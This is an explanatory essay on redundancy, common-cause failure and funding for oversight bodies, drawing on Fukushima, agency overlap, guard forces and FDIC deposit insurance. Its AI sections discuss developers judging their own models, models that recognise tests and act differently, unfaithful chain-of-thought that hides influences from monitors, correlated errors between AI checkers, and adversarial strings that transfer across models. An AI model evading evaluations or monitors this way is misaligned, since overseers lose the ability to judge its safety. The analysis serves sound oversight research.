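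Losing CISA today would still leave a serious gap, because it remained CVE's only federal sponsor in August 2026. Europe's own database uses CVE identifiers, and ENISA has yet to reach the top level of supervision that CISA and MITRE hold. A sudden lapse does seem less likely than in 2025, and more people could help rebuild the service after one.

### AI developers as their own judges

With advanced AI, the first safeguard to imagine failing is the developer's own judgement that a model is safe to release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary company commitments as the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. If a company misjudges its own model, there may be no other safeguard to catch the mistake before it affects the public.

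Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release but has no legal power to block a release, and its American counterpart has struggled to keep a director. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous general-purpose model, but much of the evidence it would need comes from the developer. Companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. The test for each of these outside checks is whether it would catch a danger the developer missed and whether anyone could then act in time.

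Self-assessment can fail even though a developer's staff know the model best and most don't want to release something dangerous, because the same organisation makes the assumptions, checks them and loses out from any delay. Boeing's engineers knew their aircraft best, but the company still misjudged how pilots would react. An outside reviewer who relies on the developer's tests may repeat its mistake, much as the aviation regulator did when it accepted Boeing's view of pilots' reactions.

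Access alone may not solve this. Rost argues that overseers must be able to evaluate a system independently, and that this gets harder as the system's abilities outgrow theirs. A court could assess a secret sentencing formula if the company disclosed it. But if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, overseers can't determine whether it is safe even with full access to its inner workings and training records. Rost supports the argument by comparing six existing arrangements, but was the only rater and acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

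### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read it, often with the help of another AI system, for signs that a model misunderstands its task or intends something harmful. This takes few resources and can reveal a problem before the model acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several leading laboratories, called this monitoring a new but fragile opportunity and recommended using it alongside other methods.

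Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. A model may have to write out more of its reasoning for a long and difficult task than it does to use a hint, but the result shows that a reader can miss something that influenced the answer.

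In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less informative. This makes the reasoning less useful as a safeguard, and the loss would be easy to overlook. Staff could read as many pages as before, find fewer problems, and conclude that the model had become safer. The change does not show that the model was hiding anything, since reasoning can become less informative for innocent reasons.

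The effect of losing a model's written reasoning as a safeguard depends on which other safeguards remain. A developer might still limit which systems the model can reach, check its actions and require human approval for risky ones. If those measures would stop the harm on their own, losing the written reasoning would be a setback but not a disaster. But if the developer had relaxed them because the reasoning seemed reassuring, safety would have come to depend on the reasoning alone, without anyone deciding that it should.

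### When one strong safeguard is better

Critics of adding more checks argue that several weak safeguards can be worse than one strong one, because everyone assumes that somebody else will catch the mistake. For example, three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 20 would all fail together one time in 8,000, slightly more often than a single safeguard that fails one time in 10,000. If the people in charge of the three relax because the others exist, and each safeguard then fails one time in 10, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. A flaw shared by all three would make them fail together even more often.

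Clear responsibility also has practical advantages. Rost rates accountability as strong in the American system for approving medical devices that use AI, where one agency reviews the evidence and can order recalls or withdraw its approval. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. Most of them do one narrow task, however, and the agency's reviewers can still judge how well they perform.

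Some engineering safeguards have no practical substitute. A nuclear reactor can't carry a spare pressure vessel, so British regulators accept a vessel without a second barrier against its sudden rupture if the owner provides exceptional evidence about its design, manufacture and inspection. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse came close to failing because the inspections that justified this kind of trust had deteriorated.

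Relying on one strong safeguard is therefore reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone can measure the load, and it stays well within the design limit or grows slowly enough for staff to strengthen the safeguard in time.
- Realistic tests would reveal a fault before an emergency does.
- One named body is responsible, and it can stop the activity if the safeguard is in doubt.
- No single missed payment or political decision can remove it.

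Showing that a safeguard is reliable takes many trials, even for simple equipment. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They can run that many on a valve, but a new AI model may behave differently from the one they tested last year, so they would have to start the trials again.

Advanced AI only partly meets the condition about responsibility. It is usually clear which company built a model, but the company that would have to stop a release would also lose money by stopping it. The other conditions are further from being met, since nobody can yet measure the load and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

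## When do backups help, and when do they add risk?

If only one safeguard protects against a harm, the obvious remedy is to add a second, which engineers call redundancy. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Making one safeguard a hundred times as reliable would usually cost far more than buying two.

But failures are rarely completely unrelated. In 1983, mechanics left the rubber seals off an oil plug on each of the three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three engines lost their oil on the same flight. A year earlier, volcanic ash had stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia. Both crews restarted at least one engine and landed safely. These were common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables several safeguards at once. The engineering paper *Redundancy Killers* (1998) adds that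 a failure can cascade, as when a bursting pump cuts the power cable of the spare pump beside it.

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for this in the 1970s. In his beta-factor model, a share β of each safeguard's failures strikes all the copies at once, and the rest are independent. If each copy fails with probability *q*, all *n* copies fail together with a probability of about

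β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*

With *q* at 1% and β at 0.1, two copies fail together about 0.11% of the time, or about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Arrangement (β = 0.1 between copies) | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1% |
| Two copies | 0.108% |
| Three copies | 0.100% |
| One copy and a different safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 0.100% |
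| Two copies and a different safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 0.011% |

A third copy reduces the risk by only about 7%, because it shares the flaw that disables the other two. However many copies the owner buys, the chance of total failure stays above 0.1%. Adding a different kind of safeguard instead reduces the risk by 90%, even though it fails ten times as often as a single copy. Lowering β would also help. If the owner gave the two existing copies separate power supplies and this halved β to 0.05, they would fail together 0.059% of the time.

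The table optimistically assumes that the different safeguard fails for entirely unrelated reasons. Nobody can estimate β precisely for most safeguards, because joint failures are rare.

### The generators at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept giving off heat, and the cooling equipment needed electricity. The emergency diesel generators started as intended, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's owner. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later and left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working.

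Ten of the generators were in basements and needed seawater for cooling, which came from pumps in the open on the shore. The other three were air-cooled. Two of these, serving Units 2 and 4, were on the ground floor of another building, but the flood reached their switchgear in the basement. The third, at Unit 6, survived because it was in a separate building farther inland and higher up, and needed no seawater pump.

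Units 5 and 6 shared the surviving generator. TEPCO says working generators, batteries and power trucks spared both units from major damage. Both units were also shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck, so their fuel was giving off less heat than the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3, which melted.

Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the ground at Fukushima Daiichi's damaged units about 10 metres above the sea, and the flood at 14 to 15 metres. If the height of the ground is the capacity, the margin (capacity divided by flood height) was about 0.7. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company had not strengthened the plant by 2011.

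Thirteen generators that each fail to start one time in 100, for unrelated reasons, would almost never all fail together, so the plant was well protected against mechanical breakdown. But backups built to the same design limit give no protection once the load exceeds that limit. A different design doesn't help either if one essential part has the old limit, as with the two air-cooled generators whose switchgear was in the basement.

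Adding backups of the same strength helps less as the load grows. Two sea walls of equal height, one behind the other, might each have a 1% chance of breaking in a given year. If breaks are independent, the chance that both break in the same year is 0.01%. The chance of a storm surge higher than both walls might also start at 0.01%, but double every five years. After 20 years it would be 0.16%, sixteen times the chance of a double break. A third wall of the same height would then remove only about 6% of the total risk.

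### Overlapping agencies

The political scientist Martin Landau applied the engineers' reasoning to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Administrative reformers wanted to remove every overlap between agencies. Landau objected that an organisation without overlap works only if each of its parts is perfectly reliable.

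Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, so the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time. Giving every step a backup would raise that to 99% if the backups failed independently, or to about 90% if a tenth of each step's failures also disabled its backup. Overlap also helps to reveal mistakes. The same article reports that the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and found out how excessive this was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

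Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's ideas on American public transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), and developed the work into a book, *Parallel Systems* (1985). He studied three places:

- In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains over some of the same routes. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had breakdowns and labour disputes, but trouble at one agency did not stop the other. Together they were more reliable than either alone.
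- In Washington, a single agency ran both. It did better than Bendor expected, mainly because the railway's designers had chosen cautious technology. But managers neglected the old buses for several years while they finished the railway.
- In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two agencies proposed rival transport plans. The rivalry gave legislators a real choice and produced a design that neither side had foreseen, but the dispute became excessively personal.

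Three cases are too few to settle the question, and the Washington result shows that good equipment can make up for a lack of overlap. Bendor found no clear evidence that merging the agencies there saved money in itself, though cutting bus routes that ran beside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake tested the Bay Area system again by closing the Bay Bridge for a month. Many commuters switched to the trains in the tunnel beneath the bay. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* notes that the tunnel had "huge and underused capacity", which a reformer might well have called waste the year before.

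Landau's arithmetic doesn't account for agencies working less hard when they have a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies that choose their own effort and may want different policies from the politician who oversees them. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

For example, suppose an agency catches 90% of dangerous products if it works hard and 50% if it doesn't. Each product caught is worth 10 to the agency, whoever catches it, and hard work costs 3 per product. An agency on its own works hard, because the extra 40 percentage points are worth 4. With a second agency facing the same choice, hard work is worth only 2 to each, because the other catches half the products even if it doesn't work hard. So neither agency works hard, and together they catch 75% instead of 90%.

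If each agency got credit only for what it caught itself, hard work would again be worth 4, and together they would catch 99%. The result depends on how the government judges the agencies, so it isn't an argument against overlap in general. Ting also finds that overlap can help when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's, but helps less if even one agency's aims are fairly close to the politician's. Overlap can be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

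### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear near accidents had supported Perrow's theory of normal accidents, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards might make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Adding guards can add a common cause of failure, because any of them might secretly be working for the attackers. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards murdered her. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five contains one about 0.5% of the time, and a force of 20 about 2% of the time. But Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a traitor matters less in a large force. One traitor among five guards would be disastrous against three attackers, but in a force of 20,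 the other 19 should still win. This argument holds for a gunfight, but not where one person acting alone can do the damage. For those tasks, Bunn points to the rule that two people must always be present, which a small force may lack the staff to follow.

People may also work less carefully because they expect a colleague to do the job. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing 26 people. The second pilot was there partly to confirm independently what the helicopters were. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) explains that he couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them.

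How much this matters for guards depends on how their effectiveness falls as more are added. Sagan used the example of a guard who is 75% effective alone, and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn showed that the result changes completely if each addition instead reduces effectiveness by a percentage of what is left. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

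| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a force of six guards is useless, which is hard to believe when many sites employ far more. But no public data existed on the true figures, and Bunn suggested getting them from exercises in which mock attackers fight the guards with something like laser-tag weapons. The guards know when an exercise is happening, so it may hide the laziness that researchers want to measure.

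Bunn also objects to rating guards by a fixed percentage, since a force that can beat three attackers may lose to ten. Twenty guards can fight off a larger attack than five can, but putting more generators in the same basement at Fukushima would not have protected them from a higher flood. Before adding a unit, it helps to ask whether it would raise the load that the whole group can withstand or only replace a unit that breaks. Extra pumps and inspectors can often do both, if someone plans for them to work together.

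Growing quickly can also add risk. Bunn cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that American nuclear plants responded to new security orders after 2001 by lengthening shifts, rushing background checks and putting pressure on pay. An inspectorate that doubled its staff in a year could face similar problems.

Sagan's remaining concern is that people who feel protected take more risks. The managers who overruled the Challenger engineers argued that each joint had a second rubber ring in case the first failed. But both rings were made of the same rubber and were equally cold, so the cold that threatened the first ring also weakened the backup.

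People sometimes use up the whole benefit of a safeguard in this way, but not always. When a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, their drivers drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers of the cars without them. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found no such effect for seat belts in the United States, where wider use reduced deaths. Part of the difference may be that drivers can feel good brakes each time they use them but rarely notice a seat belt's protection. If so, organisations are most likely to take extra risks when a backup makes daily work faster. Setting a safe limit on that work before the backup arrives would help preserve the benefit.

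### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI companies increasingly use one model to mark another's answers, review its code or watch for misbehaviour, because people can't check everything. Research from 2025 suggests that a checking model from a different company is less different from the model it checks than it appears.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. They tested 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which covered 349 models and had more wrong answers to choose from, they picked the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

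Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. On those questions the models often agree, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure does not mean that a checker would miss 60% of another model's mistakes, because the checker often knows the right answer.

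Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more carefully, since two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement takes into account the probability each model gives to every answer. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, if both are right 90% of the time on ten-option questions, they would agree on about 81%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

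The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between resemblance and marks was 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models also resemble good judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

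Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because people find the most capable models' mistakes hardest to spot.

The two papers both use data from the same public leaderboard, so they are not fully independent evidence, though Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets. Both papers predate the models of 2026, and most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Checking a computer program or a long plan may be easier than writing one, which would make a similar model a better checker than these results suggest. People also make shared mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions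 failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Beta-factor reasoning can also be applied to models that check other models' work. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of its tasks, and 40% of those mistakes come from a flaw that the checking model shares. The checker misses all of these and 10% of the rest, so about 2.3% of tasks get through with a mistake. If it didn't share the flaw and missed only 10% of all mistakes, the figure would be 0.5%. Adding a second checker with the same flaw lowers the 2.3% only to about 2.0%. If the company instead adds a test, such as running the code, that catches half of all mistakes whether or not they come from the shared flaw, the figure falls to about 1.2%.

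An attacker makes matters worse by searching for the shared weakness. Zou and colleagues (2023) found strings of text that made openly available models obey harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models they had not used in the search. The strings worked about 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Those models are out of date, but the result shows that an attack can transfer well from one model to another, and that real differences between models can greatly reduce its success.

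AI checkers are therefore useful additions, but a company shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. It can measure how much their failures overlap by planting known mistakes and counting how many get past each checker and how many get past all of them. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend testing each pair of model and judge against correct answers. But a model that recognises a test could fool ten evaluation teams that use the same test, much as one flood reached several generators at Fukushima.

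### What makes a backup worth its cost

A backup's value depends mostly on the safeguards already in place. Suppose an emergency arises once a year and does $10 billion of damage if every safeguard fails. Using the figures in the first table, a second copy of the safeguard prevents an average of $89 million of damage a year. Adding a third copy prevents only another $0.8 million, while adding a different safeguard that fails 10% of the time instead prevents another $9.7 million.

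Backups can cause problems of their own. In 1966, a metal plate that had been added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. False alarms are a more common problem. If either of two sensors can shut down a plant, the plant will have about twice as many needless shutdowns as it would with one. Requiring both to agree would prevent most of these, but the plant would then be unprotected whenever either sensor failed. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when two agree.

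A backup is most likely to be worth this trouble if it has a different design, and in particular a different limit. A body that tests AI for danger could, for example, examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Hiring a second company to repeat the same questions would mostly protect against carelessness.

Separate funding matters because a budget cut, like a flood, can disable a backup along with the system it backs up. Two inspectorates paid from the same budget line could both lose their staff at once, even if their methods differ. The funding must also cover spare capacity, which looks wasteful in years when it isn't needed.

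Whoever runs the backup should be able to act without permission from whoever runs the main safeguard. Otherwise, one mistaken decision can stop both. In Washington, the same managers ran the buses and the railway, and they let the buses decline while they built the railway. But separate managers can more easily leave work to each other, so the government has to judge each on its own results.

Regular tests provide those results, but they must cover the conditions in which the main safeguard would fail. The Deepwater Horizon's two control pods counted as backups for each other until the emergency exposed faulty wiring in both. At Fukushima, a drill that assumed flooded basements would have shown how little power remained, which routine starts of the generators would not. Staff also have to restore the backup after using it. For example, a town that uses its spare pump in one storm needs another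 spare before the next. Brooker (2019), writing about computer systems, points out that redundancy adds little in the long run if it works only once.

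## How can funding be tied to the load?

A separate budget protects a backup from cuts to the main safeguard, but either budget can still fall behind a growing load. Keeping up is hardest when every increase needs a new political decision, so some institutions rely on income that should grow without one. A common form is a levy, a compulsory charge on a regulated industry to pay for its oversight.

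Four questions help to compare sources of money:

1. Does the money grow with the load?
2. Who can cut it, or divert it to something else?
3. Whom does it make the institution depend on?
4. Does it survive a bad year?

The baseline is annual appropriation, in which a legislature sets the institution's funding each year. The funding grows only if legislators increase it, and they can also cut it. The institution depends on them, but not on the companies it oversees. This funding can hold up well in a recession, because a government can borrow to pay inspectors while the industry they inspect is losing money. It is less secure in a political crisis. Much of the American government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget.

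### A fuel tax fixed in cents

Congress last raised the federal fuel tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon of petrol. Most of the money goes into the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads and public transport. The tax seemed to match the load, because people who drove more paid more. Americans now drive about 40% more miles than in 1993, but their cars use less fuel per mile, electric car drivers don't pay the tax, and each cent buys less than half of what it did then. To keep the road programme going, Congress has moved about $275 billion from other sources into the fund since 2008.

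Raising the tax with consumer prices would have brought it to about 41 cents by 2025. That would have accounted for inflation, but not for cars that use little or no petrol. A tax on miles driven, adjusted for the vehicle's weight, would match road wear more closely. Anyone designing a levy has to choose both what to charge for and how to update the rate, and a mistake in either may take years to become obvious.

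### Fees at two American regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its money from the companies it regulates. In the 2025 fiscal year, they paid more than four fifths of its budget of about $944 million. They were charged $318 an hour for work on their own applications and inspections, plus an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor. More applications therefore bring in more fees. But the fees repay the Treasury for money that Congress has already appropriated, so Congress still decides how many people the commission can employ.

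The number of fee payers can also shrink while much of the commission's work stays the same. When reactors close, the owners of the remaining reactors have to cover more of the shared costs, which gives them a reason to lobby for a smaller commission. In 2018, Congress capped the annual fee for each operating reactor, allowing for inflation. In 2024, it ordered a lower hourly rate for companies that want to build advanced reactors, which fell to $148. Reviewing a new design may well take more expertise than reviewing a familiar one, so taxpayers now have to make up the difference to keep the reviews thorough.

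The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers better evidence of how fees affect a regulator's decisions. Companies have paid it to review new drugs since 1992, when they were complaining of long delays. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees cover roughly two thirds of the cost of drug review. The fee total changes each year with inflation and the FDA's forecast workload, so it follows the load more closely than the nuclear fees do.

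In return for the money, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

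The deadlines may still have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's group found a similar pattern in a second study in 2012. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), however, estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that were later withdrawn. By those estimates, the fees did more good than harm, though the figure for losses leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with unnoticed risks.

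Critics of industry fees worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. A company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so the agency loses no money from a single rejection. The industry's influence is more visible in the rules for using the fees. Every five years, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies before Congress renews the fees. The original law did not let the agency spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress removed the last of those limits in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

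The fees didn't free the FDA from the annual budget, either. During the 2025 shutdown, it could spend fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee.

### Money set aside in advance

Another approach is to collect money before an institution needs it. In 1983, American nuclear power companies began paying a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which was meant to cover the burial of their used fuel. The charge matched the load well, because a plant that generates more electricity also produces more waste. It brought in about $750 million a year.

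But only Congress can release the money, and it stopped paying for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada about 15 years ago, after strong opposition from the state. In 2013, a federal court found that the government could not properly justify the charge, and ordered the Energy Secretary to send Congress a proposal to cut it to zero. The government stopped collecting it in 2014. The fund now holds roughly $50 billion, mostly in government bonds, while the waste remains at the power plants. The government has paid the companies more than $10 billion from a different account in damages for failing to collect the waste.

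Germany gave a foundation both the money to deal with the lasting effects of coal mining and the power to spend it. Mining lowered the ground in parts of the Ruhr by as much as 25 metres, and those areas would flood if the pumps stopped. Pumps also have to keep salty mine water away from drinking water. The RAG-Stiftung, set up in 2007, took over the coal company's chemical business, now called Evonik, and has paid for the work since the last mine closed in 2018. It covers the cost, roughly €300 million a year, from Evonik's dividends and other investments. Its assets have recently been worth about €17 billion. The foundation depends on financial markets, and on Evonik in particular, but the regional and federal governments have promised to pay if it runs short.

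How large an endowment must be depends on how fast the cost grows. If the first year's cost is *c*, the investments earn *r* a year and the cost grows by *g* a year, the endowment has to be at least

*c* / (*r* − *g*)

If a duty costs €300 million in the first year and the cost grows by 2% a year, an endowment earning 4% would need €15 billion to fund it indefinitely. If the cost grew by 3.5% a year, the endowment would need €60 billion, and at 4% or more no sum would be enough. An endowment can therefore support a steady duty such as pumping, but not one whose cost grows by 20% a year. At that rate, even an endowment worth 50 times the first year's cost would run out in about 15 years.

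### A target that moves with the load

US law ties the size of the deposit insurance fund to its load. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers of failed banks, normally up to $250,000 each per bank. Banks pay for this through quarterly fees to the Deposit Insurance Fund. If the fund's reserve ratio, which is its balance divided by total insured deposits, falls below 1.35%, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it to that minimum, normally within eight years.

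The reserve ratio resembles a margin because it compares the fund with the insured deposits the FDIC has promised to protect. It can be far below 1 because banks seldom all fail together, and a failed bank still has assets to sell. The ratio falls as soon as deposits outgrow the fund, whereas an ordinary budget target could stay the same. The ratio doesn't measure how likely banks are to fail, but the FDIC partly corrects for this by charging riskier banks more. Rates for established community banks range from 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent), according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank.

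From 1996 to 2006, an earlier law barred the FDIC from charging healthy, well-run banks while the ratio was at or above the 1.25% target. FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the agency's history of the 2008 crisis, reports that at least 90% of banks paid nothing at any given time, even though the industry was generally prosperous. Deposits kept growing, and the ratio fell from 1.33% to 1.21%. Congress then let the FDIC charge every bank again, but also required it to give credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s. At the end of 2007, the ratio was still only 1.22%.

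By the middle of 2008, the FDIC's deposit insurance fund had dropped to 1.01% of insured deposits, below the legal minimum at the time of 1.15%. The FDIC adopted a restoration plan and raised banks' fees by 7 basis points, then collected an extra $5.5 billion in September 2009. But 140 banks failed that year, and the fund ended the year at minus $20.9 billion. The deadline for restoring the fund was extended from five years to seven, and then to eight.

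The fund was empty only on paper, because the FDIC had subtracted $44 billion for expected bank failures and still had cash for depositors. That cash was running down quickly, so the FDIC made banks pay more than three years of fees in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion on 30 December 2009. This hurt the banks less than another special charge would have, because they could count the payment as an asset and record the cost gradually. American Banker's *FDIC to Refund Nearly $6B in Overpaid Assessments* describes the refund of the money the FDIC turned out not to need.

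That rescue relied on two things that many regulators lack. The banks had plenty of cash even in a terrible year, and the FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury if the banks had been short. Congress had temporarily raised the borrowing limit to $500 billion, but the FDIC chose to keep the fund financed directly by the industry.

After the 2008 crisis, Congress raised the minimum reserve ratio to 1.35% and removed the upper limit on the fund. The FDIC studied losses between 1950 and 2010 to work out how much to save in good years. Felton (2025), in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, explains that the fund would have stayed above zero without higher fees during either crisis if the ratio had been about 2% before 2008 and more than 2.25% before the crisis of the late 1980s. The FDIC therefore has a long-term goal of at least 2%, which the fund has never reached.

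### The shortfall of 2020

In June 2020, the FDIC's deposit insurance fund held a record $114.7 billion, but its ratio to insured deposits had fallen from 1.41% to 1.30% in six months. The *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Restoration Plan* (2020) attributes the whole decline to a surge in insured deposits of about $1 trillion. The fund would have had to grow by about $14 billion to keep the ratio at 1.41%, but it grew by $4.3 billion.

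According to an FDIC fact sheet, the ratio required the agency to adopt a restoration plan with a deadline of 30 September 2028. The balance alone would have made the fund look healthy. The plan initially left fees unchanged. RegReport's *FDIC continues 2% target ratio for deposit insurance fund* (2024) reports that 2022 projections suggested the fund would miss the deadline, so the FDIC raised fees by 2 basis points from the start of 2023.

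A few months later, Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed, and by June 2023 the ratio had fallen to 1.11%. Felton puts the cost of that year's failures at $18.8 billion, more than a hundred times the yearly average for 2016 to 2022, excluding losses that the FDIC is recovering through a separate charge. Banks kept paying the higher fees, and the ratio passed the minimum again in the second quarter of 2025, more than three years early.

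The banks then asked for lower fees. In ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2025), the chief economist of the American Bankers Association called a ratio of 1.4% "an opportunity for the FDIC to reconsider current assessments". The community banks' association, ICBA (2026), has long wanted lower fees for its members once the ratio reaches 1.35%. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed to cut rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones (Orrick, *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions*, 2026). Large banks could get a further cut of up to 1 basis point by preparing data that would help the FDIC deal with their failure. Hill's *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* (2026) puts the total saving at $4 billion a year, roughly a third of the banks' bill.

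When the FDIC proposed the higher rates, it intended to keep them until the ratio reached 2%. The latest ratio, for the second quarter, is 1.48% (FDIC, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, the fund took in $4.2 billion from fees and interest and spent $0.6 billion on running costs, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*. By a rough calculation, if that net income and insured deposits both grew by 3% a year and no bank failed, the fund would take about six and a half years to reach 2%. If the cut reduced its income by $4 billion a year, it would take about twelve years.

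The case for the cut is reasonable. The fund would still grow, and banks have complained that the fees reduce their lending and profits, as Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* reports. But the ratio does not measure the condition of the banks. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* reports that banks' unrealized losses were about three times the size of the fund in the third quarter of 2026. Most of these losses would disappear if banks could hold their bonds until they mature, and the FDIC's list of problem banks had shrunk from 47 to 39. Similar losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank, however, when customers withdrew their money before its bonds matured. A legal minimum protects the fund from neglect, but it also makes it easier for the banks that pay the fees to argue that the fund is big enough once it reaches that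 minimum.

### Ten years with a growing load

This example compares a fixed budget, an indexed budget and a levy. An inspectorate starts with a load of 100 and an income of 120. Each unit of income pays for one unit of capacity, so its margin starts at 1.2. The load grows by 20% a year. The levy takes a fixed share of the industry's revenue, which grows by 30% a year. In the last column, revenue halves between years five and six, then grows by 30% a year again.

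| Year | Load | Margin with a fixed budget | Margin with 3% growth | Margin with a levy | Margin with a levy and a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 144 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 249 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 299 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.94 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 430 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 2.28 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 619 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 2.67 | 1.03 |

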